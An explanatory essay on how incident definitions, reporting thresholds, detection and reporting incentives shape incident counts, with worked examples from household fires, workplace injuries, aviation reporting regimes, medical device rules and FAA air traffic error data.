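# Incident definitions and reporting thresholds as evidence of how well safety controls work

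## What does a count of reported incidents measure?

An incident count is the number of events that somebody noticed, reported and recorded as failures, or near failures, of safety. Many dangerous industries keep one. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds a national collection of reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and cabin crew, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. The lists for artificial intelligence (AI) are newer and looser. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyses one of them, the AI Incident Database, which covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. The database relies mainly on news reports, so sampling bias strongly affects its statistics.

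A count of reported incidents depends not only on how well an organisation controls a danger, but also on how an incident is defined, whether anyone was in a position to see the event, and whether the person who saw it had a reason to report it. Regulators, companies and journalists often treat a low count as a sign that the safeguards work and a falling count as a sign of improvement. Either reading may be right, but the count alone is not enough to establish it.

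### A fire in the kitchen

Suppose a pan of oil overheats on a cooker. The hazard is the hot oil. The controls are whatever should prevent or limit harm from it, such as a thermostat, a cook who stays in the room, a smoke alarm, or a lid to smother the flames. Control quality is how reliably the controls do this when the hazard arises. If the oil catches fire and the cook gets the lid on before anyone is hurt, the household has had a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Exposure is the amount of activity in which a fire could happen, here the number of meals cooked.

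Whether a fire counts as an incident depends on who is counting. An incident definition states which events are incidents, and a reporting threshold is the level of harm, damage or closeness to harm at which an event enters the count. England's official fire figures, including the housing ministry's August 2026 release, *Detailed analysis of fires and response times to fires* (MHCLG, 2026), cover only fires that fire and rescue services attended. They leave out a fire that a cook smothers with a lid without calling anyone.

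Most household fires end without the fire service putting them out. The English Housing Survey's *Fire and fire safety, 2016-17* estimated that 332,000 households had had a fire at home in the previous two years. The fire service put out only a quarter of the fires, though it may have attended some others after they were out. *Comparison of the characteristics of fire and non-fire households* uses telephone interviews conducted by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission in 2004 and 2005 to estimate that there were 7.4 million household fires, 96.6% of which nobody reported to a fire department. On those figures, a count of reported fires would include about one in thirty household fires.

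Unreported fires also differ from recorded ones. The American researchers compared their survey results with the literature on fires that kill or injure people, and the two differed on age, education and income. In the survey, households with a member over 64 were less likely to have had a fire, people with university degrees were more likely to have had one, and income made no significant difference. Studying only serious fires would therefore give a wrong picture of who has fires.

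In the English survey, the share of smoke alarms that went off is a poor measure of how many worked. Among households that had an alarm at the time of the fire, 51% said that it went off. Where it did not, 36% of households said that they had put the fire out before it could trigger the alarm, 23% that the fire was too far away, and 15% that it was outside the house. Only 7% blamed a missing battery or an alarm that was broken or switched off, though another 19% did not know the reason.

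### From the failure to the count

A published count of incidents includes a control failure only if the event that follows meets the reporting threshold and someone notices and reports it. A clerk or analyst must then classify the report and add it to the right total.

*Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance* (Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman, 2002) adapts an Australian model that treats each step in reporting a workplace injury as a filter. For an injury to reach the main US government survey, the worker must realise they are hurt, connect the injury with the job, think it worth reporting and tell a supervisor. The supervisor must accept the complaint as legitimate. The worker must then lose a full day, go on restricted duties or get medical treatment, the supervisor must record the case in the company log, and government statisticians must include that log in their sample. The cases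 that reach the later steps are "fewer and more severe" than those at the start.

Written as arithmetic, the chain is a product of five factors:

**expected count = exposure × rate of control failure × share above the threshold × detection share × reporting share**

The rate of control failure is the number of failures per unit of exposure. The detection share is the fraction of events above the threshold that anyone notices, and the reporting share is the fraction of noticed events that people report and record under the right heading. The count is an "expected" one because actual counts also vary by chance, which matters a great deal when they are small. A change in any one of the five factors can change the total, but most readers of a count want to know only the rate of control failure.

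The easiest factor to forget is exposure, the amount of activity in which incidents could occur. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary and confidential scheme that NASA runs for the FAA, received 107,879 reports in 2019, 65,656 in 2020 and 106,087 in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The briefing doesn't explain the 39% fall in 2020, but the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic that year. The fall and later rise are therefore weak evidence that the safety of flying changed.

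The share of incidents above the threshold can be tiny. At an aircraft engine plant that Azaroff and colleagues cite, 28.4% of 306 employees had lower back pain bad enough to interfere with their daily activities, but only 2.3% of the workers lost any work time to it in a year. A count of lost-time cases would have missed nearly all of the back pain. The threshold can also change without any announcement. At a plastics plant, the human resources manager decided to record only injuries that led to hospital, cost more than $200 to treat or took three doctor's appointments. The US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), cited the plant for this in 1997. The share may also fall because a control is working. For example, a control that catches fires while they are small leaves fewer for the fire service to attend. Nobody can tell from the total alone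 whether incidents became less severe or the recording rule became stricter.

Even obvious harm won't be detected as an incident if nobody connects it with its cause. Azaroff and colleagues describe a review of 67 asthma patients in Massachusetts, 14 of whom had asthma caused by their work. Doctors had asked only two of the 14 about their jobs, and had not noted work-related symptoms in any of the 14.

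One study of 98 employees at several industrial sites found that more than 85% had a work-related illness or injury, but fewer than 5% had officially reported one. The employees feared being disciplined or seen as complainers, and their company had a goal of no reported injuries and offered rewards for meeting it. Injuries can also disappear from the count after they are reported. Investigators at a baseball cap factory found managers combining new injuries with old ones in the same report. Reports and records can also differ for innocent reasons. NASA's analysts merge several reports of one event into a single record, and according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, less than 20% of submitted reports enter the aviation database.

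Dividing the count by exposure gives an incident rate, and this is the usual remedy for comparing a large airline with a small one. It removes one factor out of five. What remains is the rate of control failure multiplied by the last three factors, so the incident rate tracks control quality only if those three are known or constant. If they are known, one can divide by them and recover the actual rate of failure. If they are merely constant, the true level stays hidden but comparisons still work, and a doubled incident rate means doubled failures. (Strictly, only their product has to hold still, but to rely on a fall in detection exactly cancelling a rise in reporting is to rely on luck.)

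Even then, the formula leaves out how often the hazard arises, which affects failures per operation along with the quality of the controls. A cook who deep-fries every evening will have more fires than one who boils eggs, even if both have the same smoke alarm. The formula also assumes that each report stands for one real event that belongs in the count. The FDA warns in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the guide to its public database of device reports, that a report does not necessarily show that the device caused or contributed to the event. Mistaken and duplicate reports raise the count while unreported events lower it, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

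### Two operators, with invented numbers

Two imaginary companies, A and B, do the same hazardous work. Each carries out 100,000 operations a year, and at both, half of all control failures lead to an event above the reporting threshold. A has good monitoring and staff who expect to be thanked for reporting, while B has neither.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 100,000 | 100,000 |
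| Control failures | 200 | 400 |
| Events above the threshold | 100 | 200 |
| Detection share | 90% | 40% |
| Events noticed | 90 | 80 |
| Reporting share | 80% | 50% |
| Reports counted | 72 | 40 |

B's controls fail twice as often as A's, yet its count makes it look much safer. Exposure can't explain this, since both companies did the same amount of work. B looks safer entirely because of the last two factors. Of the events above the threshold, 72% reach the count at A and 20% at B. B would have to record 36% of these events for the two companies' counts to be equal.

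Suppose B buys the same monitoring equipment as A, adopts A's attitude to people who report, and improves its controls so that failures fall from 400 to 200. B is now exactly as safe as A. Its failures have halved, but its count of reported incidents has risen by 80%, from 40 to 72.

The example is constructed to mislead, but its conditions are common. Probst (2015), in *Organizational safety climate*, used survey data from 1,238 employees in 33 organisations and found that the way supervisors enforced safety predicted how many accidents employees left unreported. The safety climate of the whole organisation predicted this less consistently. The share of accidents reported therefore varies with management, and the rate of failure very probably does too. A dispute over small American firms resembles the invented case. Workplaces with fewer than 50 employees report relatively few injuries.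 Azaroff and colleagues report that some researchers attribute this to lax record-keeping and point out that smaller workplaces have higher death rates, since deaths are much harder to leave out of a log than sprains. Others have found that small workplaces really are less hazardous in general, and the injury count alone is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

### Three uses of a count

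People use incident counts as a warning that something needs investigation, as a measure of performance over time or between operators, and as proof that controls work because few incidents were reported. These uses require very different data, so a dataset that suits one may be worthless for another.

A single report can serve as a warning if it is credible and detailed enough for somebody to follow up, even if nobody knows the exposure, the detection share or the reporting share. In 2023 a report to NASA's system pointed to a discrepancy between two aviation charts over the direction of a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. An FAA office confirmed the discrepancy and arranged a correction. A large count of reports can also be useful as a minimum for the number of incidents that occurred. doc.surf's *Aviation Safety Reporting System* quotes NASA's system as saying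 that it received reports of 34,404 altitude overshoots between 1988 and 1994. The system's managers argued that at least that many had occurred, probably many more, and that such a minimum is often all that decision makers need. The minimum is valid only if duplicates are removed and the reports are true, but under-reporting does not invalidate it.

Measuring performance requires far more. It needs an exposure figure, the same definition and threshold throughout, and detection and reporting shares that are either constant or measured. The bodies that run the big collections mostly say they cannot meet these requirements. The FAA advises against using reports to NASA's system for distributions or trends, though it considers them potentially very effective for identifying hazards. The FDA says its device reports are not intended for evaluating rates, tracking changes over time or comparing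 devices, because of under-reporting, inaccurate reports, unverified causes and a lack of information on how often people use the devices. These problems affect most of the terms in the formula.

People draw trends from such data anyway. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Airline Close Calls* quotes a *New York Times* analysis in which near misses in the NASA database more than doubled in a decade. The newspaper rightly noted that this might reflect worse safety or simply more reporting. A decline can be just as ambiguous. Official US workplace injury rates fell sharply in the 1990s, and Azaroff, Lax and colleagues argue in *Wounding the Messenger* that insecure jobs and falling wages probably helped create the apparent trend by keeping some workers from reporting.

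Using incident counts to judge employers can also make the counts less accurate. In some periods OSHA exempted employers with low recorded incident rates from inspections and focused enforcement on those with high rates, which gave every employer a reason to record fewer incidents. In 1987 the US National Academy of Sciences found serious and wilful under-reporting at several of the country's largest corporations, partly to avoid inspections.

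One way around this problem is to survey people instead of waiting for them to report. NASA planned to interview a range of aviation personnel to produce statistically reliable estimates of risks and trends. The congressional auditor GAO judged the design appropriate in *Aviation Safety* (2009), but found that sampling and other issues complicated the analysis. Even a purpose-built survey is difficult, but unlike voluntary reporting, it at least attempts to control who answers and what they are asked about.

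Using a low count to show that controls work requires the most supporting evidence. Comparing counts can be valid even when the share of events detected is unknown, as long as that share stays constant. But a claim that failures are rare can't be supported without knowing something about that share, because forty reports may represent forty-four events or four thousand. Anyone making that claim must show that there was enough activity for failures to appear, that the hazard arose, that somebody was looking and would have recognised an event, and that people who noticed one had no strong reason to keep quiet. Even with perfect detection and reporting, a small count leaves statistical uncertainty about the underlying rate. At the company with the goal of no reported injuries, fewer than one in twenty of the 98 employees in the study had officially reported a work-related health problem, so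 managers could not have learned from the official record that more than 85% of those employees had one.

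## What must be reported in aviation and for medical devices?

The law lists events that airlines and medical device makers must report. The rules on who must or may report, to whom, how fast and with what protection make up a reporting regime. In both industries the regime covers near misses as well as harm, but whether a particular near miss counts often depends on the wording of a list of damaged parts or on someone's opinion of what could have happened next.

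### Accidents, serious incidents and incidents

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, publishes the definitions that accident investigators use in most of the world. They are in Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention. The current edition of the annex is *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024). Operators in the United States report to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, under 49 CFR 830, the part of the Code of Federal Regulations titled *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988).

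Under ICAO's Annex 13, an accident happens between the time anyone boards an aircraft intending to fly and the time everyone has got off. Someone must die or be seriously injured from being in the aircraft, touching part of it or standing in its jet blast, or the aircraft must be missing, completely inaccessible or damaged in a way that affects its strength, performance or handling and would normally need major repair. Injuries from natural causes don't count, nor do those that people inflict on themselves or each other, so a passenger's fatal heart attack during a flight is not an accident. The American definition is shorter and covers any death or serious injury and any "substantial damage", without those exceptions for the cause of an injury.

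Both sets of rules treat an injury as fatal if the person dies within 30 days. ICAO adopted that limit "for statistical uniformity only". If a passenger dies on the thirty-first day, the event is still an accident, because the passenger had a serious injury, but it isn't counted as a fatal one.

An injury is serious if it puts someone in hospital for more than 48 hours, starting within seven days of the injury. Most broken bones also qualify, but simple fractures of fingers, toes or the nose do not. Severe bleeding, damage to an internal organ, and burns that are second- or third-degree or cover more than 5% of the body qualify too. ICAO adds verified exposure to infectious substances or harmful radiation, which the American list omits. The hospital test is easy to apply, but the result depends partly on hospital practice. A rough flight through turbulence becomes an accident if a doctor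 keeps a bruised passenger in for three days of observation, but not if the doctor sends the same passenger home after one night.

The rules on damage are less obvious. The American rule, 49 CFR 830, does not count damage confined to one engine as substantial. It also excludes bent fairings, dented skin, small punctures, ground damage to propeller or rotor blades, and damage to the landing gear, wheels, tyres, flaps, brakes or wingtips. ICAO's list overlaps with this one but exempts landing gear damage only if it is minor. A landing that wrecks only the landing gear can therefore be an accident under ICAO's Annex 13 but not under the American rule. If a drone hurts nobody, the American rule treats substantial damage to it as an accident only if the drone holds an airworthiness certificate.

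The list of exemptions has also grown. BAAI's *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13*, a page from Malta's air accident investigators, still uses an older wording that does not exempt windscreens, wheels, panels, landing gear doors or minor hail and bird damage. The current edition exempts all of them. Accident counts from before and after such a change measure slightly different things, so they can differ even if the flying was equally safe.

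Both sets of rules define an incident as any occurrence other than an accident in the operation of an aircraft that affects or could affect safety. That definition has no lower limit, so nobody could count every incident. ICAO therefore defines a narrower category, the serious incident, in which there was a high probability of an accident. ICAO notes that an accident and a serious incident differ only in the result.

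The American rule relies more on a list of events than on probability. Operators must notify the NTSB immediately of certain events even if no one is hurt and the aircraft is intact. These include an in-flight fire, a flight control failure, a crew member too ill or injured to work, and the loss of information from more than half of certain cockpit displays. For large multi-engine aircraft, the list also includes a sustained loss of thrust from two or more engines and any evacuation that uses an emergency exit system. Airlines must also report landing on a taxiway or the wrong runway.

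Some items still require judgement. An automatic warning to climb or descend away from another aircraft is reportable only if the flight was on an instrument flight plan and following the warning was necessary to avert a substantial risk of collision. Another item covers damage of more than $25,000 to property other than the aircraft. The rule does not adjust this threshold for inflation, so rising repair prices alone will bring more events above it.

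The NTSB also collects less about near misses than about accidents. After an accident, the operator must file a written report within 10 days, with a statement from each crew member who is physically able to give one. After a notifiable incident, the operator must file a report only if the NTSB requests one.

### One engine failure under different rules

Suppose one engine of a twin-engined airliner fails in the cruise. Broken blades leave through the exhaust, and the crew divert and land with everyone unhurt. Neither set of rules counts this as an accident, because the damage is limited to one engine. It is also not on the NTSB's list, which covers an internal turbine failure only if debris escapes other than through the exhaust, and a loss of thrust only if it affects at least two engines. The airline may have to report the failure to the FAA under separate maintenance rules, but it does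 not have to notify the accident investigators.

If the blades burst through the side of the engine instead, the airline must notify the NTSB at once, and ICAO lists such failures among its examples of serious incidents. ICAO classifies the event as an accident if a fragment opens a hole that lets the cabin pressure escape. It does the same if the whole engine falls off, even if the rest of the aircraft is undamaged. The same original fault, perhaps a crack that a mechanic missed, could lead to any of these outcomes, so the category depends largely on where the broken parts go.

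Investigators decide whether an aviation incident was serious by considering how it could have got worse. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Classifying Serious Incidents Based on Attachment C of Annex 13* (2022) explains the method, which ICAO introduced in 2020. Investigators first ask whether the event could credibly have become an accident. If so, they look at the remaining defences, such as crew training, air traffic control, warning systems and spare equipment, excluding any that had already failed. If an accident would have required several of these defences to fail together, the event is an ordinary incident. If few or none remained, or only luck prevented an accident, it is a serious incident.

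For the airliner in the cruise, the Australian investigators consider a diversion the most credible consequence, so they class the engine failure as an ordinary incident. If the engine of a small single-engine aircraft fails, the pilot must make a forced landing. The investigators would class that as a serious incident over a city or mountains, but as an ordinary incident over an airfield. If one engine of a twin-engine piston aircraft fails during take-off, the classification depends on the pilot's training, experience and actions, and on the land available ahead.

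They apply the same reasoning to a loss of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. If the aircraft were flying apart, a collision was not credible. If they were on a potential collision course but both crews followed automatic instructions to avoid each other, the defences were probably effective and the event is an incident. If they passed within 100 feet of each other and the controller noticed only then, it is a serious incident. (The FAA has its own categories for losses of separation and for runway incursions.)

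This method makes sense for deciding what to investigate, but using the resulting count as evidence about controls is circular unless someone checks the classifications independently. To classify an event, the investigator must first judge how good the remaining controls were. An investigator who trusts them too much will record too few serious incidents, and a reader may then take the low number as confirmation that the controls are good.

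Countries also apply the definition differently. The Australian investigators report that some states had been using ICAO's examples as a checklist, although ICAO says that an event on the list may not be a serious incident if effective defences remained. *Definition of aviation accident, serious incident and incident*, from Singapore's Ministry of Transport, gives much the same examples without that caveat. The Australians also pass on a suggestion, based on the ratio of accident to serious-incident reports in ICAO's files, that states investigate too few serious incidents. That ratio is weak evidence on its own, since nobody knows what it should be. The Australian remedy was to separate reporting from classification, through amendments due to take effect in 2023. Operators would have to report every kind of event on the list, and investigators would then decide which ones were serious.

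Airliner accidents are the easiest aviation events to turn into a rate, because they are hard to miss or hide and airlines' departures are recorded. ICAO (2024) put the 2023 rate at 1.87 accidents per million departures for scheduled commercial flights by aircraft weighing over 5,700 kg. The number of departures has to come from traffic statistics, because the reports investigators send to ICAO after each event don't show how many flights ended normally. IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance*, a summary by the international pilots' federation, lists the reports' contents as the date, the area, the aircraft model, the phase of flight and several codes for what happened.

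### Near misses and the people who report them

Unlike an aircraft accident, which leaves wreckage or injuries, a near miss may leave no evidence except the memories of the people who saw it. Regimes that collect near misses therefore rely on those people to report what happened, sometimes including their own mistakes.

The main European law is *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which has applied since November 2015. Its stated reason for collecting near misses is that safety-related incidents and deficiencies often precede accidents. The regulation covers any "occurrence". *How will Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 contribute to enhance aviation safety?*, official guidance on the website of the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), explains this as a safety-related event that endangers people or an aircraft, or could do so if nobody corrected it. Article 4 of the regulation makes reporting mandatory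 for occurrences that fall into listed categories and "may represent a significant risk to aviation safety". Individuals must report these within 72 hours of becoming aware of them, and member states may not shorten the deadline. Staff can report other events voluntarily.

Regulation 2015/1018 lists the events that must be reported, including the failure or significant malfunction of an engine. An engine failure that an American airline need not report to the NTSB would therefore enter a European airline's reporting system within three days. A reader who compared NTSB notifications with European occurrence reports might wrongly conclude that European airlines' engines were far less reliable.

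The European total depends mostly on what people notice and choose to report. EASA explains that the regulation does not cover automatic data, such as the flight recordings that airlines routinely analyse or calculations from radar tracks, though other rules may. If an airline's software finds a hundred unstable approaches that no pilot reported, they do not automatically become occurrence reports. However, such data can help the airline estimate its detection and reporting shares, by checking how many of the recorded events the crew also reported.

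The European Union rules protect people who report. Organisations must keep reports confidential and leave names out of their databases. Employers may not penalise staff for what they report, except in cases of wilful misconduct or a serious and obvious disregard of risk. Under this "just culture", as the EU calls it, a pilot who makes an honest mistake should be able to report it without losing their job. Reporters should also hear what came of their reports, because feedback encourages people to report again.

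The United States relies heavily on voluntary schemes for this purpose. The FAA's best-known scheme is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976. NASA cannot suspend a pilot's licence, and it removes names from the reports before passing on their contents. Section 91.25 of the federal aviation rules bars the FAA from using the reports for enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes, which the scheme excludes. When the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot filed a report within 10 days, the pilot had no violation in the previous five years, and certain other conditions apply.

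That bargain brings in reports the FAA would otherwise never see, but it also affects which events people report. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude and thinks a controller noticed has a strong personal reason to file, while a pilot who saw a confusing sign and broke no rule would file only to help others. If the FAA became stricter about altitude violations, reports of them to NASA could rise without any change in how pilots flew.

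Individual airlines and other aviation companies run Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAP). The company signs an agreement with the FAA, usually together with the employees' union, and a committee with a member from each party reviews the reports. The committee rejects reports that involve crimes, drugs or alcohol, deliberate falsification or an intentional disregard for safety. If it accepts a report, the employee generally avoids punishment by either the company or the FAA, though the committee may ask for corrective action such as retraining. An airline that starts a programme can therefore expect more reports, as can the industry as a whole when more airlines join.

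Protection of this kind changes how many people report, which is another reason to follow the FAA's advice against drawing trends from ASRS totals. The European Union regulation warns that trends from inaccurate data can mislead, and says that member states should not use their exchange of occurrence information to set benchmarks for safety performance. But a later passage calls for giving the public general information on the level of safety, including trends, and suggests safety performance indicators as one way to do so. These passages are compatible only if the publisher adjusts the indicators for changes in reporting or chooses measures that reporting hardly affects.

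### A faulty infusion pump

Medical device failures can also be harder to identify than engine failures, which are obvious to the crew. When a patient gets worse during treatment, nobody may know whether the device, the disease or the staff caused it. US device law therefore sets a low standard of proof for reporting.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, part of the device rules in 21 CFR 803, requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to. They must also report any malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. For example, suppose an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, runs too fast, and a nurse stops it before the patient is harmed. The manufacturer must report the malfunction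 if another like it would be likely to kill or seriously injure a patient.

The hospital, by contrast, has no duty to report the malfunction. According to MedDeviceGuide's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting*, a trade guide, hospitals have 10 working days to report device-related deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Only the manufacturer must report the near miss with the pump to the FDA, but its staff did not see it happen, so they have nothing to report if the nurse and the hospital tell nobody. Doctors and patients may choose to report to the FDA.

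The device rules define a serious injury as one that threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent permanent damage. Unlike aviation's definition, this one sets no minimum hospital stay. An injury that needs a ten-minute procedure to save a finger might therefore qualify, even though one that keeps a patient in hospital for a week of observation may not.

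In the Code of Federal Regulations (2002), "may have caused or contributed" includes failures, poor design, manufacturing faults, labelling and user error. If a pump worked perfectly but a nurse entered the wrong dose and the patient died, the death could still be reportable. Reporting such deaths is useful for prevention, since a confusing screen may have led to the mistake. But because these reports are included, the total number of reports for a pump does not measure how often the pump itself fails.

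Device manufacturers must normally report an event within 30 calendar days of learning of information that reasonably suggests it is reportable. According to a copy of the rule on CustomsMobile, such information includes opinions as well as medical and scientific facts. The deadline is five working days if the FDA has asked for faster reports or if the event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. A manufacturer may leave an event unreported if a person qualified to make a medical judgement could reasonably conclude that the device did not contribute to it, or that a recurrence would be unlikely to cause serious harm. The company that sells the device therefore often decides whether a malfunction is counted.

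The protection also differs from aviation's. A report is not an admission that the device, the company or its staff caused the event, as the FDA tells users of its database, and the company may deny that it is one. Federal law also keeps reports by hospitals and their staff out of private lawsuits, unless the reporter knew that the information was false. The FDA removes the reporter's identity before publishing a report. These rules don't prevent a hospital from disciplining a nurse for a mistake she reports.

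### What the European device rules add

Article 2 of the EU's medical device law, Regulation 2017/745, defines an incident as any malfunction or deterioration in a device's characteristics or performance. The definition also covers inadequate information from the manufacturer, undesirable side-effects, and use errors caused by the device's ergonomic features. If a nurse's typing mistake on a well-designed pump harmed a patient, it might therefore be a reportable event in the United States but not count as an incident in the EU.

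A serious incident is one that led, might have led or might lead to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. The words "might have led" cover the pump that the nurse stopped in time. On its face this definition is broader than the American test, under which a repeat must be *likely* to cause serious harm. Under Article 87 the manufacturer must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health, and two days for a serious public health threat. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an event qualifies must still report it by the deadline.

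Article 88 covers events too minor to report one by one, as well as expected side-effects. Suppose a manufacturer expects its stick-on glucose sensor to cause two rashes per 100 users. It need not report each one, but if the figure rises to six, it must work out whether the rise is statistically significant. It must report a statistically significant rise if the rise could also significantly affect the balance between the device's benefits and risks and lead to unacceptable harm. The American rules have no direct equivalent for events that are not reportable individually, although a manufacturer's trend analysis of reportable events can trigger the five-day deadline.

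Article 88 is unusual because a manufacturer cannot comply with it by counting events alone. To compare observed rashes with the expected frequency, it needs an estimate of how many people use the sensor. For all but the lowest-risk devices, Article 86 also requires it to compile sales figures, an estimate of the user population and, where practicable, how often people use the device. This comes closer to measuring a rate than any other rule described here. But the manufacturer sets the expected frequency and chooses the method and the observation period. If it forecasts six rashes per 100 users, a rise from two to six will not look unusual. Rashes that users never mention won't appear in either figure.

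### What MAUDE cannot show

According to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*, the agency receives more than two million device reports a year and publishes them in its MAUDE database. If a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a voluntary reporter all report the same event, the database has four records of it. But the FDA also lets some manufacturers summarise several events in one report. Even if every event were reported, the number of records could therefore be higher or lower than the number of events.

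The FDA warns against using the reports for rates or comparisons, and states that an event's frequency and cause "cannot be determined from this reporting system alone". Even an honest account of a single event may not show whether the device was at fault if nobody has verified the circumstances or examined the device. The agency adds in *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* that reports may be late or biased.

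The categories also depend on the reporter's opinion. A report that mentions a patient's death belongs in the death category only if the reporter believes the device was, or may have been, a factor. Two hospitals could see similar deaths after the same treatment and file them differently, and anyone counting only the death category would miss one.

A better database will not remove these limits, because the same people will decide what to report and they still won't have to say how many times the device worked. The FDA (2026) planned to replace MAUDE by the end of May 2026 with a single system for all the products it regulates, which it expects to make searching easier and publication faster. *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) was still using MAUDE that August.

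### The regimes compared

The table leaves out the finer exceptions. "Exposure" refers to whether the regime itself collects data on the amount of flying or device use, though other bodies may hold those figures.

| Regime | Is harm needed? | Who judges? | Deadline | Protection for the reporter | Is exposure recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO Annex 13 | Injury, major damage or a missing aircraft for an accident; no harm for a serious incident | National investigators | Notify other states with minimum delay | Investigations may not apportion blame | No, but ICAO adds departures for its accident rate |
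| 49 CFR 830 (US) | Not for the listed incidents | Operator | Immediate notice; written accident report within 10 days | None in this rule | No |
| EU Regulation 376/2014 | No | Staff, then their organisation and the authority | 72 hours for mandatory reports | Confidentiality; no penalty for honest mistakes | No |
| ASRS (US, voluntary) | No | The person reporting | None to report; 10 days to qualify for a waiver of penalty | Anonymity after processing; limits on FAA enforcement | No |
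| ASAP (US, voluntary) | No | The person reporting, then a joint committee | Set by each agreement | Usually no punishment if the committee accepts the report | Not in the report, though an airline knows how much it flies |
| 21 CFR 803 (US devices) | Not for manufacturers; yes for hospitals | Manufacturer, importer or hospital | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent; hospitals 10 working days | No admission of fault; identity withheld from the public | No |
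| EU Regulation 2017/745 (devices) | No | Manufacturer | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a public health threat | Confidentiality of personal and commercial data | Partly, through trend analysis and periodic safety reports |

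## Why did US air traffic error counts jump, and did control get worse?

The FAA recorded 1,234 operational errors in fiscal 2009 (October 2008 to September 2009) and 1,887 in fiscal 2010, a rise of 53%. Until 2012, the agency used "operational error" to mean a loss of separation that a controller caused. The FAA attributed the jump mainly to better reporting, but its auditors replied that controllers had also made more errors. It is hard to judge between these explanations because, within about five years, the FAA changed some of its definitions, how it treated people who reported errors and how it detected errors.

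### Grades and targets

Near an airport, controllers must normally keep aircraft at least three nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. At high altitude the horizontal minimum is five nautical miles. Separation is lost only when aircraft are too close both horizontally and vertically, so one may pass directly over another if the vertical gap is large enough.

The FAA graded each operational error by how much of the required separation remained. The thresholds below come from *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013), by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA. The last column applies the thresholds to horizontal distance alone.

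| Grade | Share of required separation kept | Distance if the minimum is 3 miles |
|---|---|---|
| A | Under 34% | Under about 1 mile |
| B | 34% to under 75% | About 1 to 2.25 miles |
| C | 75% to under 90% | 2.25 to 2.7 miles |
| Proximity event (not an error) | 90% or more | 2.7 to 3 miles |

Unlike the Australian method for classifying serious incidents, these grades did not depend on whether the aircraft were converging or flying apart. They also applied only to controllers' errors. In July 2007 a pilot near Atlanta flew in the wrong direction, and two regional jets at the same altitude came within about 3,300 feet of each other. That is about 18% of three miles, which would have been graded A, but the FAA did not grade the event because the pilot was at fault. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational Errors*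 (2009) estimated that a third of the 478 pilot-caused losses of separation in fiscal 2007 would have been graded A or B.

The FAA set an upper limit on A and B errors per million operations and lowered it every year. The limit was 2.15 in fiscal 2008, 2.10 in 2009 and 2.05 in 2010. The actual rates were 2.25, 2.44 and 3.32, so the FAA exceeded its limit by more each year.

Some facilities detected errors much better than others. At the en route centres, which handle aircraft at high altitude between airports, computers had flagged losses of separation for years. Terminal facilities, meaning airport towers and the radar rooms that guide aircraft to and from airports, relied on controllers and supervisors to report them. A terminal controller who noticed an error therefore had to decide whether to report it, even though it could lead to suspension or loss of certification.

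### Four changes to the counts

The first change came on 1 October 2007, when the FAA adopted ICAO's definition of a runway incursion. Under the old definition, an event counted only if something on the ground created a collision hazard or caused a loss of required separation from an aircraft that was landing, taking off or about to do either. The new definition covers any aircraft, vehicle or person wrongly present in the protected area of a runway. A fuel truck that crosses a runway without permission now counts as an incursion even if no aircraft is near.

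GAO reported 293 incursions under the old definition and 712 under the new one for the first three quarters of fiscal 2008. Under the old definition, there were 275 in the same period a year earlier, so incursions rose 7% on a like-for-like basis. Serious incursions, in which aircraft narrowly avoided a collision, counted under both definitions. There were 24 in fiscal 2007 and 23 in fiscal 2008 up to 16 September.

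Sources give two totals for incursions in fiscal 2007. GAO's 2008 testimony gives 370, while *FAA's Progress and Challenges in Advancing Safety Oversight Initiatives* (Guzzetti, 2013) gives 892, evidently using the new definition. Guzzetti, an assistant inspector general, put the fiscal 2008 total at 1,009. That is a 13% rise from 892, but comparing it with GAO's 370 would make it look as if incursions had nearly tripled.

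The total number of incursions is also a poor guide to the number of serious ones. Between fiscal 2008 and 2010, serious incursions fell from 25 to 6, while the total fell by only 4%. Between 2010 and 2012, serious incursions tripled to 18, while the total rose by 19%.

New ground radar probably also added to the number of reported incursions. GAO compared airports that received ASDE-X, which shows controllers the traffic on runways and taxiways, with airports that did not. Reported incursions rose by 26% more at the airports with the new radar than at all other airports with control towers (95% confidence interval 5% to 50%). The estimated effect was 37% at airports that had no earlier ground radar and 12% at airports that already had some. We would expect this difference if the new radar revealed incursions that controllers had previously missed. But the 12% estimate, like GAO's comparisons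 among busier airports, was also compatible with no effect. Officials at Seattle-Tacoma airport suggested that reports also increased because pilots and ground crews had become more willing to report their own incursions, since they expected controllers to see them anyway.

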